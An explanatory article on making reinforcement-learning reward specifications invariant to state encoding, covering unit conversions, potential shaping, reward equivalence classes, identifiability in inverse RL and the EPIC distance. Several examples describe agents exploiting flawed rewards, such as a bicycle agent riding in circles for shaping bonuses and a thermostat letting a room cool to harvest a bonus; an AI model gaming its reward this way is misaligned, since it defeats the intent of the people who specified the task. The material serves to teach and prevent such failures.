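# Making reward specifications invariant to how the environment state is represented

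## States, encodings and rewards: what has to stay the same

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns from the consequences of its actions. After each action the agent receives a number, the reward, and over many attempts it adjusts its behaviour to collect more. A reward function is the rule that produces these numbers. Designers use it to get the behaviour they want from the agent, and they either write it by hand or train a separate model to compute it.

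A reward rule such as "lose one point for each degree away from 20" takes a temperature as input, and somebody had to decide to supply it in Celsius from a particular sensor. Using a different sensor can lead to quite different behaviour even if the rule stays the same, while changing the numbers in the rule may not affect the behaviour at all. Making a reward specification invariant means working out which changes to the description of the environment, and to the reward, leave the behaviour that the designer wanted as the best available.

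### A heated room as a decision process

Researchers model such problems as a Markov decision process, which consists of states, actions, dynamics, a starting point, a reward function and a discount factor. In a heated room, for example, the state could be the temperature in whole degrees from 15 °C to 25 °C. Every few minutes a controller picks an action: heat, cool or hold. The dynamics are the probabilities of each next state, given the current state and the action. In a draughty room, heating from 18 °C might lead to 19 °C nine times in ten and have no effect otherwise. To keep the arithmetic short, we assume that heating always adds a degree, cooling always removes one (within the range) and holding changes nothing.

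The reward function R(s, a, s′) gives a number for moving from state s to state s′ by action a. If the owner wants the room at 20 °C, a natural choice is −|T − 20|, where T is the temperature after the move. This reward is zero at 20 °C and falls by one for each degree away.

A policy is a rule that fixes which action the controller takes in each state, or with what probability. The score of a run is its return, the sum of its rewards after multiplying each by a power of the discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less:

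return = R₀ + γR₁ + γ²R₂ + …

With γ = 0.9 and a room that starts at 18 °C, heating twice and then holding earns −1 on the first step and 0 on every later one, for a return of −1. No policy has a higher return from this start, so heating to 20 °C and holding there is optimal. Holding at 18 °C forever earns −2 at each step, for a return of −2/(1 − 0.9) = −20. When chance is involved, an optimal policy is one with the highest expected return, and there may be several. Regret is how much return, measured by the true reward, the controller loses by following another policy instead of an optimal one. Holding at 18 °C has a regret of −1 − (−20) = 19.

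### The same room on another thermometer

This mathematics does not specify an encoding, which is a particular way of writing the state down. In *Finite Markov Decision Processes*, a chapter of their reinforcement learning textbook, Sutton and Barto (2018) say the agent receives "some representation" of the environment's state, which can be anything from direct sensor readings to symbolic descriptions of the objects in a room. For a bioreactor, a vat of bacteria that produces chemicals, they suggest thermocouple readings, perhaps filtered and delayed, and symbols for the ingredients and the target chemical. They call such choices "more art than science". The designer chooses the encoding and then writes the reward in terms of it, so the 20 in −|T − 20| means 20 °C only because the thermometer reports Celsius.

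Now a technician swaps the thermometer for one that reports Fahrenheit and leaves the reward function alone. The formula still runs on the new readings, so no error appears, but the reward now peaks at 20 °F (about −7 °C). A comfortable room at 68 °F scores −48, while the coldest room the equipment can produce, at 59 °F (15 °C), scores −39. The best policy under this reward is to cool the room to 59 °F and keep it there. Starting from 18 °C, that policy has a return of −47.1 under the owner's original reward and a regret of 46.1, which is far worse than never touching the heater.

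The repair is to convert the reading before applying the reward. The conversion, T_C = (5/9)(T_F − 32), is an encoding map: it takes each state in one encoding to the matching state in the other. Substituting it into the Celsius reward gives

−|(5/9)(T_F − 32) − 20| = −(5/9)|T_F − 68|.

This is the pulled-back reward, the Celsius reward evaluated on Fahrenheit readings, and it gives every room the same score as before. The simpler reward −|T_F − 68|, which drops the factor 5/9, works just as well, because it multiplies every reward, and so every return, by 1.8 and leaves the ranking of policies unchanged. In *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, Ng, Harada and Russell (1999) describe this positive linear transformation as "familiar from utility theory", where a person's choices likewise determine a utility scale only up to its unit and zero point.

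Changing temperature units is harmless only if it multiplies the whole reward by the same factor. *From PID to Reinforcement Learning in Building HVAC Control* (2026), a review of heating and ventilation control, describes a controller whose reward penalises only the squared deviation from 22 °C. Measuring in Fahrenheit, with a target of 71.6 °F, multiplies that reward by 3.24 and changes no decision. The reward in *Safe Deep Reinforcement Learning for Energy-Efficient HVAC Control in Multi-Zone Residential Buildings* (2026) adds a penalty for energy use to a penalty for each degree below 20 °C or above 26 °C. Someone who changed the limits to 68 °F and 78.8 °F but kept the old weights would make discomfort count 1.8 times as heavily relative to energy use, and the controller could then use more energy. Both scales are in use. *Physics-informed Modularized Neural Network for Advanced Building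 Control by Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025), for example, has a penalty term that measures temperature violations in Fahrenheit.

This fault is harder to spot in robotics. *LLMs as MDP Designers* (2026) documents failures in automatically generated environments and rewards for simulated robots. In some of those for Ant, a walking robot, the state contained velocity relative to the robot's body, while the reward concerned velocity along a fixed axis of the world, and the code left the conversion between them ambiguous. The simulation still ran without trouble. The two velocities agree as long as the robot faces along the axis, but once it turns, the reward can count speed in the direction the robot is facing as progress towards the target.

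### Three meanings of "the same intent"

−(5/9)|T_F − 68| and −|T_F − 68| rank all policies identically, whatever the dynamics. Other pairs of rewards ask for the same behaviour in one sense and not in another. Back in Celsius, compare the distance reward −|T − 20| with a "near-miss" reward that gives 0 at 20 °C, −2 at 19 °C or 21 °C, and −1 at every other temperature. From a start at 18 °C, with γ = 0.9, three policies have these returns:

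| Policy | Distance reward | Near-miss reward |
|---|---|---|
| Heat to 20 °C and hold | −1 | −2 |
| Heat to 19 °C and hold | −10 | −20 |
| Cool to 15 °C and hold | −47.1 | −10 |

Under both rewards, the best policy from any starting temperature is to go straight to 20 °C and stay there. The two rewards therefore have **the same optimal policies in one environment**, which is enough for some purposes. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) argues that whether a difference between rewards matters depends on what they are used to compute, so someone computing an optimal policy for this room can use either reward.

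The two rewards do not produce **the same ranking of all policies in one environment**. Under the distance reward, a room stuck at 19 °C is nearly right, but under the near-miss reward it is worse than a room at 15 °C. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, treat both notions formally and note that the same ranking implies the same optimal policies, but not the reverse. The ranking matters in practice because, as Skalse and colleagues point out, learning algorithms often come with no guarantee of finding an optimal policy, and an agent that stops short will settle on a policy in the part of the ranking where the two rewards disagree. Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021), in *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, make a similar complaint about a well-known grid puzzle with a goal square and a fire square. If the task is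 just "reach the goal as fast as possible", walking into the fire and standing still for ever are both classed only as non-optimal, though hardly anyone would consider them equally bad.

Rewards can also have **the same optimal policies under any dynamics**. The near-miss reward does not meet this condition either. Suppose a cold spell leaves the heater too weak to push the room past 19 °C. Under the distance reward, 19 °C is now the best reachable temperature, but the near-miss reward is higher at any temperature below that, so a controller trained on it lets the room cool. Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2020), in *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions*, give a simpler example. A user prefers state A to B and B to C, but the agent has learned to prefer A to C and C to B. The error goes unnoticed until A becomes unreachable, when the agent heads for C, the state the user likes least.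 They count two rewards as equivalent only when both give the same optimal policies for every starting point and every dynamics. Positive scaling preserves these policies, and so does potential shaping, which adds a term γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) for some function Φ of the state.

Two rewards that rank all policies identically may stop doing so when the environment's dynamics change. Skalse and Abate show this with a slippery grid, on which an agent that steps right moves straight right, diagonally up and right, or diagonally down and right, each with probability one third. The other directions work the same way. The first reward gives 1 for any move that ends further right and −1 for any that ends further left. The second gives −1 for a move straight right and 2 for each diagonal move to the right, with the signs reversed for moves to the left. Both average 1 for stepping right, −1 for stepping left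 and 0 for stepping up or down, so they rank all policies identically on this grid. Without slipping, the diagonal moves never happen, so an agent with the first reward goes right and an agent with the second goes left.

Whether two rewards are equivalent therefore depends on the environment. The two rewards in the slippery-grid example are equivalent by either standard while the floor is slippery, but not once it is dry.

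All three standards compare behaviour, which captures less than what a person had in mind. Skalse and Abate observe that there can be several reasons for doing the same thing. Knowing which reason was the real one matters for learning an expert's preferences, but not for merely imitating the expert. Abel and colleagues distinguish the task a designer has in mind from the reward that conveys it to the agent, and note that the designer may know far more about the environment than the agent can perceive. For example, the residential heating controller's comfort penalty depends on temperature alone because the test building lacked sensors for humidity and moving air, which also affect comfort. Translating that reward perfectly into Fahrenheit would still leave those factors out.

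The choice of encoding also limits which intentions the designer can express as a reward. *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* (2024) gives the example of the instruction "always go in the same direction". If the state records only position, any reward that makes both always going north and always going east optimal makes both actions optimal in every state, so a policy that zigzags between them is optimal too. If the state also includes the previous direction, a penalty for turning can rule out the zigzag.

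### Why comparing the numbers fails

An obvious way to compare two reward functions is to subtract one from the other. The usual version, the L₂ distance, squares the difference on every transition, adds up the squares and takes the square root. In *STARC*, Skalse, Farnik and colleagues (2023) explain why this is unsatisfactory, and the heated room illustrates the problem. Let R be −|T − 20|. At 15 °C, R is −5 and 100R is −500, so they differ by 495 points even though they rank all policies identically. In contrast, 0.001R and −0.001R never differ by more than 0.01 at any temperature, but a controller maximizing 0.001R keeps the room at 20 °C, while one maximizing −0.001R drives it as far from 20 °C as the equipment allows.

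Adding a constant to every reward is just as misleading, but its effect depends on whether the task ends. In a process that never ends, adding 100 to every reward raises the return of every policy by 100/(1 − γ), or 1,000 in the heated room, so their ranking doesn't change. Sutton and Barto ask their readers to prove this, and then to consider a task that ends, such as escaping from a maze. There the constant can change which policy is best. If each step before escape loses the agent one point, it does best to leave quickly, but if two points are added to every step, it gains by staying inside. Subtracting the old reward from the new one would give the same difference on every transition in both tasks, even though the added constant is harmless in the room and can change the agent's behavior in the maze.

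A useful distance between rewards must be zero for R and 100R, and large for 0.001R and −0.001R. Building one requires knowing exactly which changes to a reward do not affect behaviour.

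## The bicycle that rode in circles: which changes to a reward leave the task unchanged

Randløv and Alstrøm (1998), in *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*, trained an agent to balance on a bicycle and ride it to a goal. An agent that starts out riding at random hardly ever reaches a distant goal, so they used shaping, an idea from behavioural psychology in which a trainer rewards small steps towards the desired behaviour. In their first experiments, the agent received a reward for riding towards the goal and no penalty for riding away from it. It learned to ride in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres around its starting point, collecting the reward during the part of each circle when it was heading towards the goal.

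A year later, Ng and colleagues showed that several well-known "bugs" of this sort share a cause, and worked out which bonuses do not have it.

### A bonus that pays for going round

A loop of four places is enough to reproduce the fault. The road runs from place 1 to 2, 3 and 4, and from 4 the agent can either enter the goal or go back to 1. Entering the goal earns 100 points and ends the run, and every other move loses one point. With γ = 1, riding directly from 1 to the goal earns 97 points, and each extra lap reduces that total by 4.

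Now suppose the designer adds 3 points for each move that brings the bicycle closer to the goal (1 to 2, 2 to 3 and 3 to 4) and nothing for the move back to 1. A lap now earns 2 + 2 + 2 − 1 = 5. The agent can always earn another 5 points by riding one more lap before going to the goal, so it maximizes its reward by never finishing.

The designer can fix this by subtracting points when the agent moves back to a less promising place. The designer gives each place a potential, a number for how promising it is. Places 1 to 4 have potentials of 0, 3, 6 and 9. The bonus for a move is the potential of the new place minus the potential of the old one. Over a lap the bonuses are +3, +3, +3 and −9, which sum to zero, so a lap loses 4 points, as it did under the original reward. The agent still gets a bonus for each move towards the goal, as the designer intended.

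### Why differences in potential are safe

With discounting, the bonus for moving from s to s′ becomes

F(s, a, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s),

where Φ is any function of the state. This is potential shaping. The theorem of Ng and colleagues states that R and R + F have exactly the same optimal policies, whatever the dynamics. It also has a converse: if F cannot be written in this form, there are environments in which adding it makes the agent choose a policy that is not optimal under R.

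The first half follows from adding up the bonuses along a run through states s₀, s₁, s₂ and so on:

(γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)) + γ(γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)) + γ²(γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)) + …

The two γΦ(s₁) terms cancel, as do the two γ²Φ(s₂) terms and so on, so after n steps only γⁿΦ(sₙ) − Φ(s₀) is left. If the run never ends, γ is below 1, and Φ is bounded, then γⁿΦ(sₙ) goes to 0 and the total is −Φ(s₀). The agent doesn't control where it starts, so every policy's expected return changes by the same amount.

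Potential shaping shifts the returns of all runs from a given state by the same amount. This preserves the ranking of all policies, not just the optimal ones. It also leaves each policy's regret unchanged, so a nearly optimal policy remains nearly optimal. Skalse and Abate also prove the converse, that only potential shaping shifts returns in this way.

Adding a constant to every reward is a special case. The 100 extra points per step in the heated room correspond to a potential of −1,000 in every state, since 0.9 × (−1,000) + 1,000 = 100.

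Any potential is safe, but some help the agent's learning more than others. According to Ng and colleagues, the ideal potential is the optimal value of each state, meaning the highest expected return from there. The optimal value of every state under the new reward is then zero, and the agent only needs to look one step ahead. Nobody knows these values before solving the task, so Ng and colleagues suggest using a rough estimate. In one of their test grids, each step gives a reward of −1 and a move goes in the intended direction with probability 0.8, so they estimated a state's value as minus its distance to the goal, divided by 0.8.

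### Why no other bonus is safe everywhere

For the converse, we compare the discounted total of a bonus F along different endless runs from the same state. Suppose first that, for every state s, all runs from s have the same total, T(s). This total is the first bonus plus the discounted total from the next state, so T(s) = F(s, a, s′) + γT(s′). Setting Φ = −T gives F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s), so F is potential shaping.

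Otherwise there are two runs from the same state whose totals differ, say by 1. Imagine an environment in which the agent's only choice is between these two runs, and an original reward that makes the run with the smaller bonus better by half a point. Adding F reverses the choice. (If the two runs cross each other's paths the construction takes more care, but the idea is the same.)

Jenner, van Hoof and Gleave (2022), in *Calculus on MDPs*, restate this argument in terms from physics. In a gravitational field, the energy needed to carry a load up a hill depends on where the path starts and ends, not on the route. Physicists call such a field conservative and describe it as the gradient of a potential. Jenner and colleagues treat states as points on a graph and possible transitions as arrows between them, and define the gradient of Φ along an arrow as γΦ(s′) − Φ(s). A return then corresponds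 to a sum along a path, and potential shaping rewards are exactly those for which this sum does not depend on the route.

The comparison yields a practical test, a version of what physicists call the curl. The test compares two two-step runs that share the same start and end states. Under potential shaping, their total discounted bonuses must match. In the heated room, suppose the designer adds 2 points for each degree that a move brings the temperature closer to 20 °C, with no penalty for moving away. Starting at 20 °C, the controller can hold twice, for no bonus, or cool and then heat, for a discounted bonus of 0.9 × 2 = 1.8. The totals differ, so the bonus fails the test. It also does harm, because the original reward deducts only one point for the moment at 19 °C. The controller therefore gains 0.8 by letting the room cool and warming it up again, and it can keep doing so forever.

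With the potential Φ(T) = −2|T − 20|, cooling from 20 °C gives a bonus of −1.8. Heating back gives a bonus of 2, which is worth 1.8 after discounting, so the two runs match. The bonuses cancel only if they use the same discount factor that the agent applies to its rewards. In some environments, a bonus can pass every two-step test and still not be potential shaping. Jenner and colleagues prove that this cannot happen if any two moves from the same state can be followed by moves that lead to a common state, as they can in the room.

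Jenner and colleagues also strengthen the converse, which says that potential shaping is the only bonus that is safe for every original reward. The original proof assumed that the designer knows nothing about the dynamics, so that any state might follow any other. Designers usually know more. For example, they may know that an agent in a grid cannot jump from one corner to the opposite one, even if they don't know where the walls are. Jenner and colleagues show that the converse still holds with such knowledge, provided that whenever two different states could come next, different actions could lead to them.

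### Tasks that end

The telescoping sum relied on γⁿΦ(sₙ) going to zero as n grows. If a run stops after N steps, the shaped return is the original return plus γᴺΦ(s_N) − Φ(s₀), and the agent's actions affect when the run ends and in which state.

*Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning* (Grześ, 2017) gives an example with two terminal states, where a run ends. Entering the first gives a reward of 0 and entering the second gives 100, so the agent should choose the second. If their potentials are 1,000 and 10, and the state before them has potential 0, the shaped rewards are 1,000γ for the first and 100 + 10γ for the second. At γ = 0.9 these are 900 and 109, so the agent chooses the first state instead. The same happens for any γ above 10/99.

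The solution is to set the potential of every terminal state to zero. The last bonus is then minus the potential of the state before the terminal one, which cancels the credit the agent has built up. Grześ had earlier tried setting the last bonus itself to zero, but this only moves the problem to the potentials of the states just before the end. On the bicycle loop, a potential of zero at the goal makes the final bonus −9, and the ride from place 1 earns 97 again.

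Ng and colleagues set the potential of the end state to zero for tasks without discounting. Grześ shows that this requirement applies more widely, including to runs cut off after a fixed number of steps. A state then needs a potential of zero when a run stops there, but can keep its usual potential when a run passes through it. This is easy to miss because a programmer who adds a time limit may not think of it as a change to the reward.

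The rule also explains why adding a constant is harmless in the room but not in the maze. If the potential is −1,000 everywhere except at the exit, where it has to be zero, the bonus on the last step must be 1,000 instead of 100. The extra 900 points make up for those the agent stops collecting when it leaves.

### Outcomes that depend on chance

Scaling and potential shaping preserve the ranking of policies whatever the dynamics. If the designer knows the dynamics, a further change becomes available.

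In the draughty room, heating works nine times in ten. Under the distance reward, heating from 18 °C earns −1 when it works and −2 when it fails, which averages 0.9 × (−1) + 0.1 × (−2) = −1.1. Another designer gives 0 for success and −11 for failure, which also averages −1.1. Expected returns depend only on the averages, so every policy has the same expected return under either reward.

Skalse and colleagues define S′-redistribution, named after the next state, as any change to the reward that keeps the expected reward of each state and action the same. This allows arbitrary changes to the reward for impossible transitions, because their probability is zero and they don't affect the average. If no action can take the room from 18 °C to 25 °C in one step, the reward for that jump could be a million without affecting behaviour. When the outcome of every action is certain, redistribution can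 change only the rewards for impossible transitions.

### When two rewards rank all policies alike

Skalse and Abate (2022) prove in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that two rewards rank all policies alike in a given environment if and only if some combination of these three changes turns one into the other: potential shaping, positive scaling and S′-redistribution. The theorem assumes that the environment has finitely many states and actions and that the agent can reach every state.

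The reason is roughly as follows. A policy's expected return is a weighted sum of the average reward for each state and action, where the weight depends on how often and how soon the policy takes that action in that state. Redistribution doesn't change these averages, so it doesn't change the sum. If two reward functions rank all policies in the same order, their expected returns can differ only in unit and zero point, as two utility scales do. Positive scaling changes the unit. Changing the zero point shifts every policy's return by the same amount, and apart from redistribution, only potential shaping does that.

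The two rewards on the slippery grid differ by redistribution. None of the three changes turns the distance reward into the near-miss reward for the heated room, because the two share only their optimal policies. Many more changes preserve the optimal policies, and Skalse and colleagues describe the full set. The designer can pick any new value for each state, then choose rewards so that the optimal actions achieve exactly that value and all other actions fall short of it by any amount.

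Knowing the dynamics makes the equivalence class larger because two rewards count as different only if their averages differ under some dynamics the designer hasn't ruled out. For a designer who knows nothing about the heater, a reward of 0 for success and −11 for failure is different from one of −1 for success and −2 for failure, because their averages differ for some heaters. Once the designer knows that this heater works nine times in ten, the two rewards are equivalent, because both average −1.1.

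Skalse and Abate show that two rewards can rank policies alike under every possible dynamics even if scaling and shaping cannot turn one into the other. In their example, one reward gives 1 if a certain action leaves the agent where it is and 0.5 if it moves the agent to a second state. The other reward swaps these two numbers, and both are zero everywhere else. Whatever the dynamics, each reward gives a positive amount on average for that action and nothing for any other, so the two always rank policies alike. If the agent stays put one time in five, the averages are 0.6 and 0.9. The second reward is then 1.5 times the first on average, but this factor changes with the dynamics, so no single scaling works for all of them. The example is consistent with the theorem of Ng and colleagues, which concerns bonuses that are safe to add to any reward, because the swap is safe only for this one.

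### What demonstrations and comparisons cannot reveal

The same classes determine what a program can learn about a reward from data. In inverse reinforcement learning, a program uses an expert's behavior to infer the reward the expert is pursuing. Other programs learn from people who judge which of two runs is better. In both cases, many rewards fit the data equally well, no matter how much data there is.

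Skalse and colleagues describe this ambiguity with invariance partitions. They treat a data source as a function from the true reward to the data it would produce, and they group together rewards that would produce identical data. The program can find the right group but cannot tell which reward in it is the true one. They also group rewards by their result in a given use, such as the optimal policy computed from them. The ambiguity is harmless for that use when all rewards that produce the same data also give the same result.

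This table shows what remains hidden with unlimited data:

| Source of data | Changes to the reward that it cannot reveal |
|---|---|
| The policy of a perfect expert | Any change that keeps the same actions optimal |
| The policy of an expert whose mistakes become rarer the more they cost | Potential shaping and S′-redistribution |
| Noisy comparisons of whole runs | Potential shaping with equal potentials in all starting states; any change to transitions that never occur |
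| Noisy comparisons of pieces of runs | Any change to impossible transitions |

An expert who makes mistakes reveals more about the reward than a perfect one. In the heated room without draughts, a perfect expert at 18 °C heats under both the distance reward and the near-miss reward, so an observer can't tell which is in force. Now suppose the expert is Boltzmann-rational: the probability of each action is proportional to e raised to β times the action's value, where β measures how reliable the expert is. Compared with heating at once, holding for one step first loses 1.9 points under the distance reward and 0.8 under the near-miss reward. With β = 1, the expert therefore heats 6.7 times as often as it holds under the distance reward and 2.2 times as often under the near-miss reward, so the observer can tell the two rewards apart.

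This works only if the program has a correct model of how the mistakes arise. If it uses the wrong value of β, it will get the scale of the reward wrong, but Skalse and Abate show that this doesn't change the ranking of policies. They also show that no other error in this model of the expert is guaranteed to preserve the ranking. Real people are not Boltzmann-rational, so the second row of the table is a best case.

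Comparing whole runs from the same starting state can't reveal potential shaping, because the shaping terms telescope and add the same amount to every run. If the potential differed between two starting states, comparing runs from both would reveal it. Comparing pieces of runs reveals shaping completely, because the bonus for a piece also depends on the state where it ends. This assumes that people judge a short clip only by the rewards inside it. Someone who gives a clip extra credit for ending close to the goal is in effect adding a potential, and the program will learn the shaped reward.

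If people always choose the better piece, the program learns only the order of the values. In a task with a single reward per run, outcomes worth 0, 4 and 10 points would then produce the same choices as outcomes worth 0, 6 and 10. But an agent that can either take the middle outcome for certain or toss a coin between the other two, which is worth 5 on average, should gamble under the first set of values and not under the second. With noisy choices, people would pick the middle outcome over the worst one more reliably if it were worth 6 than if it were worth 4, so the program could tell the two sets apart.

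### When the ambiguity does harm

Most of this ambiguity is harmless as long as the environment stays the same. Skalse and colleagues conclude that demonstrations and noisy comparisons are enough to find an optimal policy, with error-free comparisons the notable exception. *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (2024) adds that a program with a correct model of a Boltzmann-rational expert will learn a reward that ranks all policies in the same order as the true reward. Demonstrations by a perfect expert are enough to find an optimal policy but not to recover this ranking, as the near-miss reward shows.

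The trouble begins when someone trains the reward in one environment and uses it in another, such as a simulator and then a real robot. Suppose the heater in the draughty room wears out, and heating now works one time in ten instead of nine. Holding and cooling still work as before. Here are three rewards for heating from 18 °C, which agree everywhere else:

| Reward | If heating works | If heating fails | Average, old heater | Average, worn heater |
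|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distance reward | −1 | −2 | −1.1 | −1.9 |
| Large penalty for failure | 0 | −11 | −1.1 | −9.9 |
| Payment for failure | −2 | 7 | −1.1 | 6.1 |

No demonstration with the old heater could distinguish these rewards. With the worn heater and γ = 0.9, a controller with the distance reward keeps trying to heat the room, for an expected return of about −12 from 18 °C. With the large penalty for failure, trying until the heater works has an expected return of about −54, so it is better to hold the room at 18 °C forever, for a return of −20. With the reward for failure, the controller keeps trying to heat the room because failures are rewarded, and whenever the heater does work, the controller cools the room back to 18 °C and starts again.

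The worn heater is one example of a general problem. The rewards for success and failure must satisfy one equation to average −1.1 with the old heater, and a second equation can set their average with the worn heater to any number. Both equations can be solved together as long as the two heaters have different probabilities of success. Skalse and colleagues prove more generally that, for any averages we choose at the states and actions where the dynamics have changed, some reward has those averages under the new dynamics and is indistinguishable from the true reward under the old ones. Data that cannot reveal redistribution therefore guarantees nothing about those states and actions.

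A designer could try to avoid this by using rewards that depend only on the state and action, which leaves nothing to redistribute. This only partly solves the problem. Skalse and Abate point out that potential shaping then takes the form R(s, a) + γE[Φ(S′)] − Φ(s), where E[Φ(S′)] is the average potential of the next state. That average depends on the dynamics, so a bonus that was harmless in the old environment may not be harmless in the new one.

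Skalse and Abate find the same weakness with the discount factor. A program that assumes the wrong γ can learn a reward with the wrong optimal policies. They find this surprising because researchers often choose γ somewhat arbitrarily, and it is hard to tell afterwards which value an expert used. Changing the starting state does no harm. All these results concern exact guarantees. Skalse and Abate expect small errors in γ or in the dynamics to usually lead to similar policies, but they do not prove it.

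More varied data helps, and Skalse and colleagues suggest observing experts in several environments. Demonstrations with both the old and the worn heater would distinguish the three rewards in the table, because a controller's choices with the worn heater depend on the averages in the last column.

### One reward to stand for each class

When many rewards are interchangeable, it is convenient to pick one as the standard. In *On Reward-Balancing Methods for Reinforcement Learning*, Baroncini, Gharesifard and Notarstefano (2026) use group theory to do this for rewards that depend on state and action under known dynamics. Each potential is an operation that turns one reward into another, and applying two in turn is the same as applying their sum. The rewards reachable from a given reward form its orbit, and two rewards are equivalent if they share an orbit.

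They prove that each orbit contains exactly one reward in normal form, in which the best action in every state has a reward of zero and all other actions have zero or less. Their smallest example has one state and two actions, with rewards 1 and 2. Shaping can only add the same number to both, so the normal form is −1 and 0. (Similarly, when a language model writes a single reply to a prompt, shaping can only add a number that depends on the prompt.) In the undisturbed heated room at 18 °C, the normal form of the distance reward is 0 for heating, −1.9 for holding and −4.61 for cooling. The fallible expert's choices revealed the same 1.9 difference between heating and holding, and such an expert's choices reveal only the normal form.

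A controller with a reward in normal form can take an action worth zero in each state. But reaching the normal form requires the ideal potential, which is the optimal value of every state, so finding it is as hard as solving the task. Baroncini and colleagues study methods that approach the normal form step by step by adjusting the reward, whereas most algorithms adjust the policy.

Researchers choose other standards for different purposes. *Preprocessing Reward Functions for Interpretability* (2022) looks for the equivalent reward that is easiest for a person to read, by training a neural network to supply the potential. Liu, Summa and colleagues (2026), in *Behavior-Discriminative Reward Shaping for Reward-Robust Reinforcement Learning*, use a standard reward to prepare agents for mistakes in the reward function. During training, an adversary searches a set of plausible rewards for the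 one under which the agent does worst. In their simplest example, two actions have rewards between 0 and 1 and lead to the same state, so only the difference between the rewards affects the choice, and the square of possible reward pairs reduces to a line. Without a standard reward, random errors in the adversary's estimates can make it switch among equivalent rewards. Liu and colleagues report higher returns and faster training across their benchmarks when they remove these duplicates. They require the potential to be zero at the start of a run, because otherwise equivalent rewards would give the same policy different returns and the worst case could change.

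Jenner and colleagues choose the equivalent reward with the smallest sum of squares over all possible transitions, and prove that there is exactly one. Unlike the normal form, this reward can be found without solving the task, and related standards can be estimated from a sample of transitions. However, the designer must decide how much weight each transition gets in the sum. Equal weights seem neutral when the list of states is finite, but Jenner and colleagues note that with continuous states, what counts as equal depends heavily on how one parameterises them. If one designer recorded the size of a square room as the length of its wall and another recorded its floor area, and each spread the weight evenly, they would arrive at different standard rewards for the same task.

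## Gridworld and maze rewards compared without training a policy

The usual way to check a learned reward function is to train an agent on it and watch what the agent does. Gleave and colleagues call this the rollout method and point out that an agent may behave badly because training failed, even if the reward is fine. They also note that the reward can be wrong about situations that never came up during the test, which good behavior would not reveal.

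Equivalent-Policy Invariant Comparison (EPIC) is a distance that compares reward functions directly. It first replaces each reward with its canonical form, a standard member of its equivalence class, and then measures how closely the two canonical forms are correlated.

### Four rewards on a nine-cell grid

The first examples use a 3×3 grid in which an agent can step to a neighbouring cell or stay where it is, with discount factor γ = 0.99. The Sparse reward gives 1 for entering or staying in the goal, which is one corner of the grid, and 0 for everything else. The Dense reward gives 3 for staying at the goal, −1 for staying in any other cell, and −4, 0 or 2 for moving between cells, depending on the move.

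Multiplying Sparse by 4 and adding potential shaping gives Dense, so the EPIC distance between them is 0. Part of this is easy to check. Away from the goal, stepping out of a cell and back under Dense earns 2 and −4 in some order, for a total of −2 (ignoring the slight discount). Staying put for two steps also earns −2, so Dense gives the agent no reason to wander.

The other two rewards, Path and Cliff, depend only on the cell in which the agent ends up. Gleave (2022), in *Towards Trustworthy Machine Learning*, a dissertation that extends this work, gives the values:

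| | Path | Cliff |
|---|---|---|
| Top row | 0, −1, −1 | 0, −1, −1 |
| Middle row | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 |
| Bottom row | −1, −1, 4 | −4, −4, 4 |

When every move goes where the agent intends, Path and Cliff have the same optimal policy. An agent that starts in the top corner with reward 0 moves down to the middle row and follows it until it is above the goal. On a slippery floor, an agent in the middle row sometimes slides into the bottom row, which loses 1 point under Path and 4 under Cliff. If slips are likely enough, the best policy under Cliff is to walk along the top row, despite its −1 penalties, to avoid sliding into the bottom row.

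Someone who trained agents only on the dry floor would see identical behaviour and might conclude that the rewards were equivalent. The EPIC distance between the rewards is 0.27, and computing it doesn't require simulating a slippery floor.

### Removing the shaping

The canonical form of a reward R is

C(R)(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + E[γR(s′, A, S′) − R(s, A, S′) − γR(S, A, S′)].

The lowercase letters stand for the transition we are scoring. S and S′ are independent random draws from the same distribution over states, A is a random draw from a distribution over actions, and E is the average over these draws.

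The formula is easier to read with a shorthand. Let m(s) be the average reward for leaving state s by a random action to a random state, and let m̄ be the average of m over all states. Then

C(R)(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + γm(s′) − m(s) − γm̄.

Each added term undoes one effect of shaping. If s has a high potential, every move out of s earns less, and subtracting m(s) cancels this reduction. If s′ has a high potential, moves into s′ earn more and moves out of it earn less, so adding γm(s′) cancels the extra reward for entering s′. The last term removes any constant added to all rewards. The correction is itself potential shaping with m as the potential, plus a constant, so C(R) has the same optimal policies as R. In the canonical form, the average reward for leaving any state is zero.

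To verify that shaping cancels, replace R with R + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s), and write Φ̄ for the average potential. The average reward for leaving s becomes m(s) + γΦ̄ − Φ(s). The four terms of the canonical form then change as follows:

| Term | Change caused by shaping |
|---|---|
| R(s, a, s′) | γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) |
| γm(s′) | γ²Φ̄ − γΦ(s′) |
| −m(s) | −γΦ̄ + Φ(s) |
| −γm̄ | −γ²Φ̄ + γΦ̄ |

The changes add up to zero. This relies on S and S′ having the same distribution, because otherwise their averages of Φ would differ and not cancel.

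For a numerical check, take two places, X and Y, and a reward of 1 for ending a move in Y. Let γ be 0.9, give both places equal weight, and add a potential of 0 at X and 10 at Y:

| Move | Original reward | Shaped reward | Canonical form of both |
|---|---|---|---|
| X to X | 0 | 0 | −0.5 |
| X to Y | 1 | 10 | 0.5 |
| Y to X | 0 | −10 | −0.5 |
| Y to Y | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |

Under the shaped reward, leaving X earns 5 on average and leaving Y earns −5, so m̄ is 0. The canonical reward for moving from X to Y is therefore 10 + 0.9 × (−5) − 5 = 0.5. The formula also gives 0.5 for the original reward.

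The canonical form in this table is just the original reward minus its mean of 0.5. The same is true of any reward that depends only on the next state. The average reward for leaving a state is then the same number μ everywhere, and the formula reduces to

C(R) = R(s′) + γμ − μ − γμ = R(s′) − μ.

Path, Cliff and both rewards for the heated room are of this kind, so canonicalising them only subtracts a constant.

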